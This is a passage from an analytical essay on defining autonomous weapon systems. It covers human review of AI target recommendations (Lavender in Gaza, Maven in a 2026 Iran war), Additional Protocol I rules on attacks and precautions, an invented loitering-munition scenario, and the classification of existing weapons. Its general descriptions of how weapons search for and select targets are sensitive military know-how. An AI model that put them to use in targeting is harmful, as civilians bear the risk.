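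The study's design suggests a better test of human evaluation than whether the operator had a veto and didn't use it. The researchers could detect the adviser's influence because they had first recorded each person's own judgement. A weapon could require its operator to enter what the picture shows before seeing the system's label. The log would then contain some evidence that a person had evaluated the data. Operators with only seconds to act would find this difficult and might enter the same answer every time.

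### Lavender and the 20-second check

Some computer systems recommend targets to people well before a strike but do not control weapons. The ICRC classes them as "decision support systems" rather than AWS. The fiercest dispute over human checking has been about one of these systems, Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza.

In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, Abraham (2024) cited six intelligence officers and reported that the Israeli military had used AI to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. Four of the officers said the system had linked as many as 37,000 men to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad at one stage early in the war, according to a Guardian article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and had "zero added-value as a human". At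 that rate, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

According to the investigation, as quoted by Longreads (2024), officers were not required to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence behind the choice. One source said he normally used the 20 seconds just to make sure that the target was male. Fortune (2024) contrasts this with earlier practice, when the military allowed an assassination only after a thorough assessment had found that the target was a senior Hamas operative. The Conversation cites a 2023 Middle East Eye report in which an Israeli intelligence source called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all".

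The Israeli military (IDF) denied much of this in a reply to the Guardian. It said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It described the system in question as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it contains no list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. According to the IDF, its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm.

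These accounts conflict more over what the system does than over how people checked its output. The IDF described the checks its directives require, and the officers described what they did, so both could be telling the truth about the checks. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, also finds the accounts partly consistent and asks whether anyone vets the targets after the system first identifies them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, but cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

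If an analyst examined the intelligence on a suspect and found it convincing, a human evaluated the data, and the strike would clearly fall outside Brehm's definition. If the officers' account is right, hardly anyone evaluated the data, and a check of the target's sex is very weak evidence that anyone did. Even so, a bombing that followed would normally fall outside the definition, because people ordered it against a particular place at a particular time, and the bomb did not search for anyone who fitted a profile. Many of Lavender's records also may not have been "sensor data" in Brehm's sense.

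### Target recommendations in the Iran war

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran that began on 28 February 2026 raised the same question at a larger scale. The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that incorporated Anthropic's AI model Claude. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays reports in the Washington Post and the Guardian that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

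*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that AI helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 within a month. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that humans still pulled the trigger, and quotes a US Central Command spokesman as saying that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster".

People may still have looked at the data for each target despite the pace. Money.bg's Bulgarian news article *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели* reports that about 20 people could now do targeting work that once took 2,000 analysts. If 20 people shared 1,000 targets equally and worked for 24 hours, each target would get about 29 minutes of one person's time. But NDTV also describes an ambition to make "a thousand decisions" in an hour, which would leave the same 20 people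 72 seconds for each. Determining which figure is closer to the truth would require the staffing numbers and the logs.

Extra minutes also help only if people use them to question the machine's output. The Decoder reports that David Leslie, a professor of ethics and technology at Queen Mary University of London, warned of "cognitive off-loading", in which people feel detached from a strike because a machine has done the thinking. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must still know when to question machine recommendations.

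A strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, shows why the age of the data matters. Iranian state media reported 165 dead, many of them children. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Money.bg reports a preliminary American finding that a US cruise missile had probably hit the school because the coordinates were out of date. Satellite images showed the building had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017. This is a second-hand account of an unfinished investigation, and stale coordinates do not show that an AI system recommended the school. But if the finding is right, a person who compared the coordinates with a recent image might have prevented the attack. Brehm's definition would not cover the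 strike in any case if people had fixed where the missile would land.

Research on an earlier use of such software gives little support to the idea that machine recommendations protect civilians by themselves. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American AI-assisted targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after AI was introduced, but this does not prove that the software was the cause, since strikes can become more frequent or more dangerous for other reasons.

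### Why a quick check leaves the same concern

Article 36 has treated target-recommendation systems as separate from autonomous weapons while objecting to both. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) called on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. They see a pattern of more attacks with "scant human evaluation" and argue that both technologies undermine laws built around human decisions. For someone wrongly listed as a target, it makes little difference whether a machine fired or an officer approved the strike after 20 seconds.

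Brehm anticipated part of this in her 2019 note for Article 36. She saw similar concerns in "signature strikes", American drone attacks on groups of men whose behaviour or other characteristics seemed to match those of militants, even though her definition excludes such drones. An operator who watches a group of men for an hour and then applies a crude rule about their age and movements has evaluated the data. The rule may still be a poor guide to who is a fighter, however conscientiously the operator follows it.

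Defenders of recommendation systems can answer that human analysts working without AI also make mistakes and get tired. If software sorts the intelligence well, analysts may have more time for difficult cases. That is a good reason to treat these systems differently from weapons that fire by themselves, but only if the military uses the saved time for checking. The officer who described Lavender said he used the time it saved to approve more targets.

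### A standard in the definition, or in the rules

One answer is to include the quality of the evaluation in the definition, so that an AWS would be a configuration that applies force without *meaningful* human evaluation, or without evaluation by a trained person who has enough time and can refuse. Human Rights Watch did something similar in 2012 when it counted weapons with very weak supervision as fully autonomous. A weapon would then stay in the category even if a tired operator had to press a button to approve each strike. A rule written for AWS would automatically cover strikes approved without meaningful evaluation, provided the weapon otherwise fit the definition.

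If only adequate human evaluation counted, nobody could classify a weapon without first judging its crew. An inspector would have to know how long they looked, what they understood and how many targets they were handling, and the classification might change between shifts. A fixed minimum time would be easier to check but arbitrary, since the Patriot crew had a minute and still shot down a friendly aircraft. Requiring adequate evaluation in the definition also makes the rules harder to state. If a weapon under adequate human evaluation is by definition not an AWS, a rule that every AWS must be under adequate human evaluation contradicts itself.

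The alternative is to keep the definition factual and address the quality of the evaluation in separate rules on human control. The only test in the definition would be whether a person evaluated the data before force was applied. Engineers and lawyers could settle much of this from the design, by checking what the display shows and whether the weapon waits for a response. The rules would cover training, workload, time and the power to refuse. The ICRC takes this approach, defining AWS without reference to the quality of supervision and separately proposing requirements for effective supervision and timely intervention. Brehm's note for Article 36 also separates the two. She argues that weapons must leave room for "deliberative reasoning" but does not include that requirement in her definition.

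Under this arrangement, an army could have an operator glance at each picture for a second and then claim that none of the rules on AWS applied. Closing this loophole would require rules that also cover weapons outside the definition, and perhaps systems like Lavender and Maven, which would mean persuading governments to regulate far more of what their forces do.

The factual definition still seems the better choice, provided it includes modest minimum conditions. The person should see enough to be able to reject the machine's assessment, should look before force is applied, and should be able to prevent it. Each condition is a yes-or-no question about how people and equipment are arranged. How well the person evaluates the data is a matter of degree, and rules can set different standards for targeting a missile over open sea and a man in a street.

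Governments may find it hard to agree on such rules. Varella (2026), who reports on the talks for a group that campaigns for a treaty, writes in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the United States refused to accept the term "human control" at the GGE's March 2026 session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations considered the American phrase too weak to protect civilians. An officer who honestly trusted the software for 20 seconds might well meet that standard. Moving the standard into the definition would not avoid this dispute, because the same governments would still have to agree on what "meaningful" means.

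## Deciding to attack and approving each engagement

An operator who checks a sensor image judges a single engagement. The human decision to attack in Brehm's definition comes earlier and can cover many engagements, so a weapon that meets her definition does not initiate the attack itself. The ICRC notes that some supporters of these weapons say the machine makes a "decision", but insists that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack.

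A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 expert meeting said that with C-RAM, a defence against rockets and mortars, the commander keeps the decision to attack by choosing when to activate the system, and can deactivate it at any time. On this account, nobody has to approve the interception of each mortar round. Whether such a decision is legally sufficient depends partly on the legal meaning of "attack".

### What the law counts as an attack

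Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on conducting hostilities, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so someone defending a base can be attacking in the legal sense. The article doesn't specify how many shots, targets or hours one attack may include. Brehm reports in her note for the organisation Article 36 that most commentators think an attack "as a whole" can include a series of uses of force, several targets and several weapons. On that view, a battery that fires 60 shells at an enemy company over ten minutes carries out one attack.

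The ICRC instead treats each occasion on which an autonomous weapon selects and engages a particular person or object as a separate attack, but holds that all of these attacks begin when a person activates the weapon. One activation could therefore begin a dozen attacks, most of them on targets that nobody has yet seen. The ICRC reasons that the law requires humans to assess an attack, and that with these weapons they can only do so before activation. It also points to the CCW's rules on mines, under which several of the duties that normally govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

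Other lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) cites writers who say it begins when the weapon selects a target or releases force. It also cites Jonathan Kwik, who attributes much of the dispute over whether autonomous weapons are legal to differing ideas of how much an attack includes. On the narrowest idea, every firing is a separate attack, which would essentially rule these weapons out. Brehm's definition is compatible with either of the broader ideas, because it requires a human decision to attack but does not specify how many attacks, in the legal sense, that decision starts.

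Whether an operation counts as one attack or several can change whether it is legal. Suppose a commander expects to destroy 12 tanks with 12 strikes, and expects one of the strikes, next to a farmhouse, to kill five civilians. The commander weighs those deaths against the advantage of destroying all 12 tanks if the operation is one attack, but against the advantage of destroying only one tank if each strike is a separate attack.

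Ten states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have said that attackers should assess military advantage from the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as those on several radars in one air-defence system, but says that even an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits. Strikes on twelve tanks that happened to be in the same district would probably not count as one attack, though a commander might argue that they should if the tanks all belonged to one battalion.

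### Who must take precautions

Article 57 of the Protocol places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are military and that no other provision of the Protocol forbids attacking them. If they can choose between targets that offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must also warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it.

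When governments negotiated the article in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically meet these duties. The British military manual extends them to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, as long as he has some discretion over how to carry out the attack. Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, considers this view better and says it now dominates state practice. Under this view, an operator who can refuse a strike has duties too. Brehm reads the phrase as pointing to military commanders "rather than sensor technicians or program designers", so a commander could not excuse a bad strike by saying that an engineer had already made the decision in the target profile.

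The negotiators of Article 57 rejected a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had correctly identified their targets, because several governments thought this unrealistic. The agreed text requires attackers to do what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances, so a commander can comply with it and still hit the wrong target.

The duties also continue after the order to attack. Attackers must do what they feasibly can to halt the attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm is excessive. Much of the difficulty with autonomous weapons comes from this condition, because neither fact can become apparent to a commander who receives no information about what the weapon has found.

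### The same mission under three arrangements

This invented mission shows how much a single decision can leave undecided. A commander has 12 loitering munitions with one warhead each, and a report that enemy armour is moving through a 4 km by 4 km area of farmland. Each munition has a camera and a stored profile of armoured vehicles. The commander launches them at 14:00 and can recall by radio any that have not yet struck. Versions of the mission differ only in the orders and the human involvement.

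In the *open search*, the commander orders the munitions to strike any armoured vehicle in the square during the next two hours. The munitions send no pictures back.

In the attack on an *observed column*, a drone crew films nine armoured vehicles driving along a road. An officer studies the pictures at 13:55 and decides to attack those nine. The munitions receive the column's position and direction and images of the vehicles, then find and strike them.

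With *individual approval*, the munitions search the whole square, as in the open search. When one finds a match, it sends an image to an operator and waits for an answer.

| | Open search | Observed column | Individual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the vehicle? | The munition's software, within a class that the commander set | The officer, who picked out all nine | The operator, from the vehicles that the munitions found |
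| What did people know about it, and when? | Nothing about this vehicle; at 14:00 they knew only that armour was in the area | Its type, position and surroundings at 13:55, and later if the drone kept watching | Whatever its image showed shortly before the strike |
| What could they still cancel? | Any munition that had not struck, but without knowing what it had found | Any munition that had not struck, with good information if the drone kept watching | Each strike, until the operator approved it |

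In all three cases, the commander makes a decision to attack that may be lawful or unlawful, and the same munitions may destroy the same vehicles. But the time between the last human judgement about a vehicle and the strike on it varies greatly. In the open search, nobody ever makes a judgement about the particular vehicle, and if the strikes fall evenly over the two hours, they come an average of one hour after the commander's order.

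The power to cancel is also of limited use in the open search. If seven munitions have struck by 15:00, the commander can still recall the other five. But if one of those five is about to hit a tractor, the commander does not know that anything is wrong or which munition to recall.

Individual approval takes little of the operator's time here, since reviewing twelve images at 30 seconds each would take six minutes. But it requires a radio link that can carry images, so jamming would stop every strike. The open search would continue under jamming, but the operator could not recall it.

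Brehm's definition clearly covers the open search. It excludes individual approval if the operator actually evaluates each image. The observed column is harder to classify because a person chose the vehicles, but nobody set the time and place of each strike or looked at the footage from the munitions' own cameras.

### When people choose a group of targets

The American directive has a separate category, "semi-autonomous", for weapons intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". This would probably include the munitions sent after the column. But the definition includes no criteria for what makes a target group specific, and an officer might describe "the enemy armour in this square" as a group too. The open search would then look semi-autonomous.

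Diplomats in Geneva faced the same problem. The June 2026 draft of the GGE's characterization excluded a weapon when the people responsible for an attack determined "the specific target or group of targets", but it was unclear how specific the group had to be. In September 2026, delegations asked what the phrase "specific group of targets" meant in what had become paragraph 25, and the Chair put an answer on record shortly before the GGE adopted its report.

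According to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript, the Chair said the phrase refers to a grouping that the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined". His example was "a particular formation that the personnel identified". He contrasted this with a category or class in which the system itself determines which objects to identify, select and engage. Choosing such a class does not exclude a weapon from the characterization.

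On this understanding, the officer who picked out the nine vehicles chose a specific group, while the commander of the open search chose a class. Drawing a square around the class makes the attack smaller, but it is still an attack on a class because the munitions determine which objects in the square to strike. The Chair's answer is therefore more precise than the American wording, though the two may well agree on this mission. Another difference is that the directive refers to what a weapon is intended to engage, whereas the Chair said that the characterization depends on what a system is capable of doing.

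The Chair's example is somewhat ambiguous because a "formation" can be nine vehicles on a road or a battalion spread across a district. If officers know only that the 3rd Battalion is somewhere in the square, and the munitions find its tanks by their shape, they have named a formation but the software determines which vehicles to strike. The Chair asked delegations to read the subparagraph's two sentences together and consistently, which weighs against treating a class of vehicles as a group just because the officers can name the unit. A practical test is whether the officers could point to a vehicle before launch and say whether it belonged to the group without knowing how the munition would classify it.

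Choosing a group of targets properly protects people only if the munitions can keep track of that group. Suppose an armoured ambulance joins the column at 14:05, or the nine vehicles turn off the road and another convoy takes their place. A munition that searches for armoured vehicles near the column's expected position might strike the ambulance or the other convoy. Sari uses "individuation" to mean confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that people assessed. Similarly, the Norwegian military manual requires attackers who lose sight of a person they have identified to identify that person again.

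Brehm's definition has no clause about groups, so whether the attack on the column uses an AWS depends on this connection. If the drone and the munitions keep track of the same nine vehicles, a person has evaluated sensor data on the targets, and the arrangement is not an AWS. If the munitions begin a new search when they arrive, the drone pictures are no better than a day-old satellite photograph, because nobody has evaluated the data on whatever the munitions find. The arrangement is then an AWS, even though the officer meant to attack nine particular vehicles.

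The software can still have to choose among the targets in a group. If the officer had only four munitions for the nine vehicles, the software would determine which four to hit. Article 57's rule about choosing the target that endangers civilians least might then matter, for example if three of the vehicles were passing a school. The Chair's understanding would still seem to exclude this weapon from the characterization, because people determined the whole group.

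### The case for human judgement on each strike

Moyes argued at the ICRC's 2016 meeting for human control over individual attacks. He takes "those who plan or decide" in Article 57 to mean humans. In a passage that Sari quotes, Moyes concluded that a machine cannot identify and attack a military objective unless a human applies legal judgement to an attack "on that specific military objective at that time". In his view, programming the machine to do this alone would be "an abrogation of human agency with respect to the law".

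This position depends on limiting what counts as one attack. If a two-hour search by 12 munitions can be one attack, someone could argue that a week-long search of a whole province by 500 munitions is one too. A single decision on Monday would then have to satisfy the duties of precaution for every strike until Sunday. The law would still require verification and a weighing of civilian harm, but the people responsible would do both before they knew of any actual target, so the duties would have almost no effect.

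That is a strong objection to letting an attack grow without limit, but a less convincing argument that a human must approve every engagement, because governments could instead limit the area, duration and number of strikes that one decision may cover.

Brehm argues in her note for Article 36 that people who decide on an attack may choose not to attack even when a person fits the description of a valid target, as when a soldier lets a fleeing enemy go. Commanders who put the decision into an algorithm in advance give up that choice. Brehm calls this "pre-binding" and considers it unacceptable. She was writing about weapons aimed at people, and her argument has less force for weapons that intercept rockets, because few defenders would want to let a rocket through.

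The ICRC counts each strike as an attack but does not demand approval of each one. In its view, users must assess every possible strike beforehand and keep gathering information where feasible, so advance instructions alone are not a sufficient precaution. A weapon that does not let its users intervene in time should have a mechanism to destroy or neutralize itself, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose.

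The ICRC also argues that the rules on precautions may require an attacker to use a weapon that allows human intervention before the strike, if this is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. In its view, choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse the attacker from taking that precaution. In the invented mission, a commander with working radio links and a free operator might therefore have to approve each engagement individually if this would spare civilians. If jamming made approval impossible, Article 57 would not require it, though the commander might then have to shorten the search or call it off. This seems the most plausible reading of the existing text. Article 57 does not generally require a human to approve every engagement, but its duty to do what is feasible can require approval in a particular attack.

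### The case for one lawful decision

In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) argues that the law does not require human judgement in selecting and engaging targets. He reads Article 57 as prescribing an analysis without requiring a human to perform it, and he thinks weapons might one day do that analysis as well as people, or better. He also points out that states in the CCW had not acknowledged a requirement for human involvement in each targeting decision, and that their views differed too widely to show that a prohibition already existed.

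Jensen's second argument proves less than the first. Disagreement among states is good evidence that they have not created a new rule, but it does not show how a court should interpret a treaty they had already accepted. The first argument also has a limit. It does not support the use of a weapon that only compares shapes and heat with a profile, because if the law requires an analysis that the weapon cannot perform, people must perform it.

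Jensen quotes the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the law's focus on humans as a product of its history and wants lawyers to explore an alternative. The United Kingdom argued more cautiously in 2019 that human control comes from the cumulative effect of safeguards throughout a weapon's development and use, and that examining only the moment of selection would therefore be too narrow.

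Another position is that humans must make the legal decision but may make it well in advance. Sari cites Marco Sassòli, an IHL specialist, who thinks that planners may be far from an attack in time and place. They must define the parameters by which the machine attacks and make sure it has the information it needs to apply them. On this view, the law requires a lawful decision with foreseeable results, but not another human act before each strike.

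In the session where the Chair explained his understanding of groups, Türkiye's delegate said that one paragraph of the GGE's report did not preclude autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including for self-protection and navigation. The United Nations transcript also records Türkiye's view that the report's references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

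The statement may not amount to endorsing the open search. Navigation does not involve selecting targets, and self-protection is a narrower task than searching 16 square kilometres for tanks. But a government could describe "any armoured vehicle in this square until 16:00" as authorised mission parameters, and the statement does not specify how narrow the parameters have to be. Türkiye is also not a party to Additional Protocol I. It said that in accepting the report, it was not acknowledging the report's formulations as settled customary law, which would bind states regardless of the treaties they had joined.

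The ICRC's point about advance instructions is the obvious objection to authorisation by parameters. Supporters can answer that the duty to cancel applies only when a problem becomes apparent, and that Article 57 requires only what is feasible. Both points are correct, but on their own they would let an army escape the duty to cancel by buying munitions that send back no information. The duty to choose feasible weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm makes this harder.

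### Verification after the weapon is launched

Sari accepts that machines may do part of the legal work but denies that people can finish it before launch. He divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that was assessed. Military forces already spread these tasks over several stages and people, ending with the identification of the actual target just before the strike.

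He argues that the duty concerns particular objects because Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked". Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives in general is not enough, because the object in front of a sensor may be a lorry. The appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal reasoned similarly in 2009, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević. It required civilian and military targets to be distinguished case by case, and refused to judge the lawfulness of attacks by the character of the zones where they took place.

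At 14:00 in the open search, the commander can determine that enemy tanks are lawful targets and set how certain a match must be. The commander cannot verify the vehicle that a munition will find at 14:40, because nobody has found it yet. The munition must gather the remaining information, assess the match and confirm the object. Sari therefore concludes that the duty continues after activation and that the weapon performs part of the work needed to meet it. The people who planned the attack remain responsible for ensuring that this work gets done.

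This creates a problem for the ICRC, which says that humans cannot delegate legal determinations to machines but does not regard every autonomous weapon as illegal. Sari thinks these positions are inconsistent. If only humans may verify a target, and they cannot do so until the weapon has found it, no autonomous weapon could comply with the law. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but Sari would instead give up the ban on delegation, because he finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves these tasks for humans.

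The ICRC can fairly reply that, in simple surroundings, assessing a whole class of targets comes close to assessing each member. A commander might establish, for example, that only enemy warships could match the profile in an empty stretch of sea. The reply doesn't work for farmland with tractors, buses and refugees. Sari's distinction between a class and a particular object therefore matters most where civilians are present, which is also where the ICRC wants to forbid these weapons, so their disagreement may have fewer practical consequences than the legal argument suggests.

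It still affects proportionality. Sari argues that nobody can weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage without knowing the actual target and what is next to it. He sees three ways to meet this duty after launch:

- The weapon can send information to people who make the assessment, which slows the attack.
- The weapon can make the assessment itself, but he says that current AI systems lack the sophistication for it.
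- Designers can program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or civilian objects, which would make it much less useful in many places.

The first way brings the open search close to individual approval. Sari does not claim that the law always requires it, so his analysis does not establish a right to human approval before each strike. It does show that a lawful decision at 14:00 must be followed by further legal work if the target is still unknown.

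### A crew that surrenders after launch

At 14:20 in the same mission, the crew of an enemy tank stop in a field, climb out and raise their hands. At 14:40 a munition detects the tank with the crew standing beside it.

The crew are now protected from attack, but the tank is still a military objective, and the attacker could lawfully destroy it once the crew had moved away. A lawyer might therefore argue that the munition attacks the tank and harms the crew only incidentally. Article 57's rule on proportionality does little to protect the crew, because it covers harm to civilians and the crew are soldiers. Their protection has to come mainly from the ban on attacking people who are out of the fight.

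Moyes's argument gives the clearest answer for the open search. He says the law requires human legal judgement, and no human applied any to this tank at 14:40. If the operator had to approve each strike, they might see the raised hands and refuse.

An artillery crew may fire at a tank whose occupants surrender while the shell is in the air. If nobody could have known of the surrender in time or stopped the shell, few people would say that the gunners broke the law. The law therefore cannot require human judgement at the moment of impact. An operator who approved a munition's strike at 14:39 would have the same defence if the target's crew raised their hands five seconds later. It is reasonable to accept a delay of 30 seconds and reject one of 40 minutes, but Article 57 sets no cutoff between them.

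The ICRC's approach depends on what the commander could have foreseen at 14:00. Nobody could predict which crew would surrender, but a surrender during two hours of fighting would not be surprising. If enemy crews had been surrendering all morning, a search that left the commander unable to see another surrender would be hard to justify. A shorter search, or live pictures with a working recall signal, would solve much of the problem.

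The case also exposes a gap in the ICRC's proposal to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. By 14:40 the crew's legal status has changed since launch, even though the tank's has not. The ICRC does warn that large-scale use of weapons that target people but cannot detect surrender could amount to a denial of quarter, which means fighting so as to leave no survivors. Munitions aimed at tanks could raise a similar concern when crews have no safe way to abandon their vehicles.

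Those who require only a lawful decision with a foreseeable result can consider the strike lawful, like firing the artillery shell. The commander had no sign of surrender at 14:00 and gave a reasonable order. This defence is weaker if surrender was foreseeable, because the commander should then have allowed for it in the mission parameters. For instance, the munition might break off its attack when it detects people standing beside a stationary vehicle. That rule would save this crew, but not one that waved a white flag from the hatch. Soldiers could also learn to protect a working tank by standing next to it. Jensen would not object to a machine that recognised surrender as reliably as a person does, but his argument does not excuse this munition, which recognises only tanks.

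On Sari's analysis, the munition correctly confirms that it has found an armoured vehicle, but verification also requires checking that no provision of the Protocol forbids the attack. The munition's profile doesn't cover that question, and no person is looking. The commander could still argue that no better check was feasible, but that would be hard to maintain if the same munitions could have sent an image to an operator, as they do under individual approval.

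If the officer is still watching the observed column through the drone when the nine vehicles halt and their crews come out with raised hands, the surrender is apparent and the officer must recall the munitions. If the drone has already left, the officer knows no more about the surrender than the commander of the open search, despite having personally chosen every vehicle.

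## Which existing weapons fall within the definition

Three questions, taken in order, are enough to classify most weapons under Brehm's definition:

1. Did a person decide to attack?
2. Do sensors and a target profile, rather than a person, fix the specific time and place of force?
3. Does a person evaluate the sensor data on that target before force reaches it?

A weapon in use is an AWS when the answers to the three questions are yes, yes and no, in that order. The question about a decision rarely excludes anything, because somebody nearly always launches, lays or switches on the weapon, but it does exclude accidents, such as a mine that explodes in the lorry carrying it. The answers in the table are interpretations of the 2019 wording, not official rulings.

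| Weapon and how people use it | Human decision to attack? | Sensors fix time and place? | Human evaluation first? | AWS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Yes, on laying it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naval mine that detects ships or submarines | Yes, on laying it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sensor-fuzed shell (Smart 155, BONUS) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Phalanx gun on automatic | Yes, on switching it on | Yes | No | Yes |
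| Patriot on automatic | Yes, on switching it on | Yes | No | Yes |
| Patriot with an operator approving each launch | Yes | Yes: they set the point of interception | Yes, if the operator studies the track | No, but doubtful if the operator sees only a symbol |
| Missile locked on by its operator before launch | Yes | Yes: impact depends on where the target goes | Yes | No |
| Missile that can pick a new target after lock-on | Yes | Yes | Not for the new target | Yes |
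| Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts radars | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Remotely piloted drone | Yes | No: the pilot does | Yes | No |
| Drone that guides itself to a target its operator marked | Yes | Yes, over the last stretch | Yes | No, if it keeps to that target |

### Mines and sensor-fuzed shells

A soldier who lays an anti-personnel mine knows exactly where it is, but has fixed only where force could occur. Whether and when it occurs depends on what steps on the plate or pulls the tripwire. A weapon falls outside the definition at this question only if a person fixes both the time and the place of force, as a gunner does when firing a shell at a crossroads at noon. If a soldier instead watches the path and sets off the mine's explosive by wire, it is not an AWS, because a person chooses the moment after looking.

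Brehm's note for Article 36 concerns hostilities during an armed conflict. Strictly, a mine that kills a farmer ten years after the peace treaty is outside its scope, although the mine works as it did during the war. Anyone who turned her working definition into treaty language would have to decide whether to accept this exclusion.

Sari's reason for leaving mines out altogether is that they typically react to whatever disturbs them without comparing possible targets, so they don't select anything. But Brehm's definition requires only that a target match a profile, and a mine with a 10-kilogram trigger has a profile. Sari's argument also fits a pressure plate better than it fits the CAPTOR, an American naval mine that released a torpedo when it detected a stored submarine signature. The CAPTOR is no longer in service, but the ICRC's 2016 report lists a Russian and Chinese mine, the PMK-2,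 that works in much the same way. According to a speaker at the ICRC's meeting, nobody could communicate with these mines after laying them, so their users could not even veto an attack.

The two sensor-fuzed shells are simpler to classify, because their sensors determine which vehicle they hit. The ICRC notes that some call such munitions "semi-autonomous" because a human launches them at a specific target area. Under Brehm's definition, a target area is not specific enough, because a few hectares can contain a tank, a tractor and a farmhouse, and the crew has not chosen among them.

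### Guns and missiles that defend against attack

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that has defended ships since 1980. According to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, the gun's control system checks whether an object is coming closer, whether its predicted path leads to the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects within a set range of speeds, which the crew can adjust.

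This profile includes nothing about what the object is. An aircraft that flew towards the ship at a matching speed could fit it, and SIPRI says that equipment for recognising friendly aircraft is uncommon on guns of this kind. The profile works because very little except a missile behaves this way close to a warship. In automatic mode, Phalanx carries out every step from search to firing without operator input, then assesses whether it has destroyed the target. The crew can abort the process, but Phalanx does not need their approval to fire.

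Systems that protect tanks from rockets and missiles fit the definition even more clearly. SIPRI identified 17 models and found that all were designed to handle everything from detection to firing on their own, because a person could not react in time. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to respond can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the launcher is at least 400 metres away. Nobody could study a picture that quickly, so a rule requiring human evaluation of each engagement would effectively ban these systems.

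Patriot works at longer range and leaves the operator more time. SIPRI describes two modes for air-defence systems in general. In one, the operator must approve every launch and can also influence the engagement at one or more other points. In the other, the system fires on its own within set parameters, while the operator supervises and can abort. For Patriot, the choice of mode depends on the kind of threat, how soon it will arrive and the circumstances of the operation. The crew and battery together are an AWS in the automatic mode, but not in the approval mode, provided the operator studies the object's track. The Tornado shooting of 2003 showed that the operator may have little information on which to base a decision.

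SIPRI cautions that public information is too scarce to compare how armed forces use these modes. For example, it only assumes that close-in guns normally run in automatic mode with a person able to abort. The classification of each mode is fairly secure, but how often crews use each is much less certain.

### Missiles and munitions that search

When an operator locks a missile on to a target before launch, the missile's seeker follows the heat or radar signature of an object the operator has already evaluated. The missile is therefore not an autonomous weapon, even though the target's movements determine where and when it hits.

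Before launching Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile, operators can assign it an area and judge whether friendly forces or civilians are at risk there. The missile then uses high-resolution radar to search the area for armoured vehicles, and reportedly rejects cars, buses and buildings. Because it needs no human approval after launch, it is an AWS when used this way, but not when an operator guides it with a laser. In 2017, SIPRI described Brimstone as the only guided munition then in service that could select its own targets.

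A weapon's accuracy does not affect whether it is an autonomous weapon system (AWS). The Naval Strike Missile compares infrared images with stored models of ships. Its Norwegian manufacturer, Kongsberg, says it has close to zero probability of attacking a civilian ship by mistake. Even if that is correct, the missile is an AWS when operators send it to find any ship that fits a given class.

Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is the standard example of a weapon that searches. Its users launch it into a predefined area, where it detects radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and dives on the source of any match without further confirmation. A later version, the Harpy NG, can circle for nine hours. In 2017 SIPRI found only four loitering munitions in service that could find, track and attack targets entirely by themselves, all of them Israeli. Most others were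 remotely controlled.

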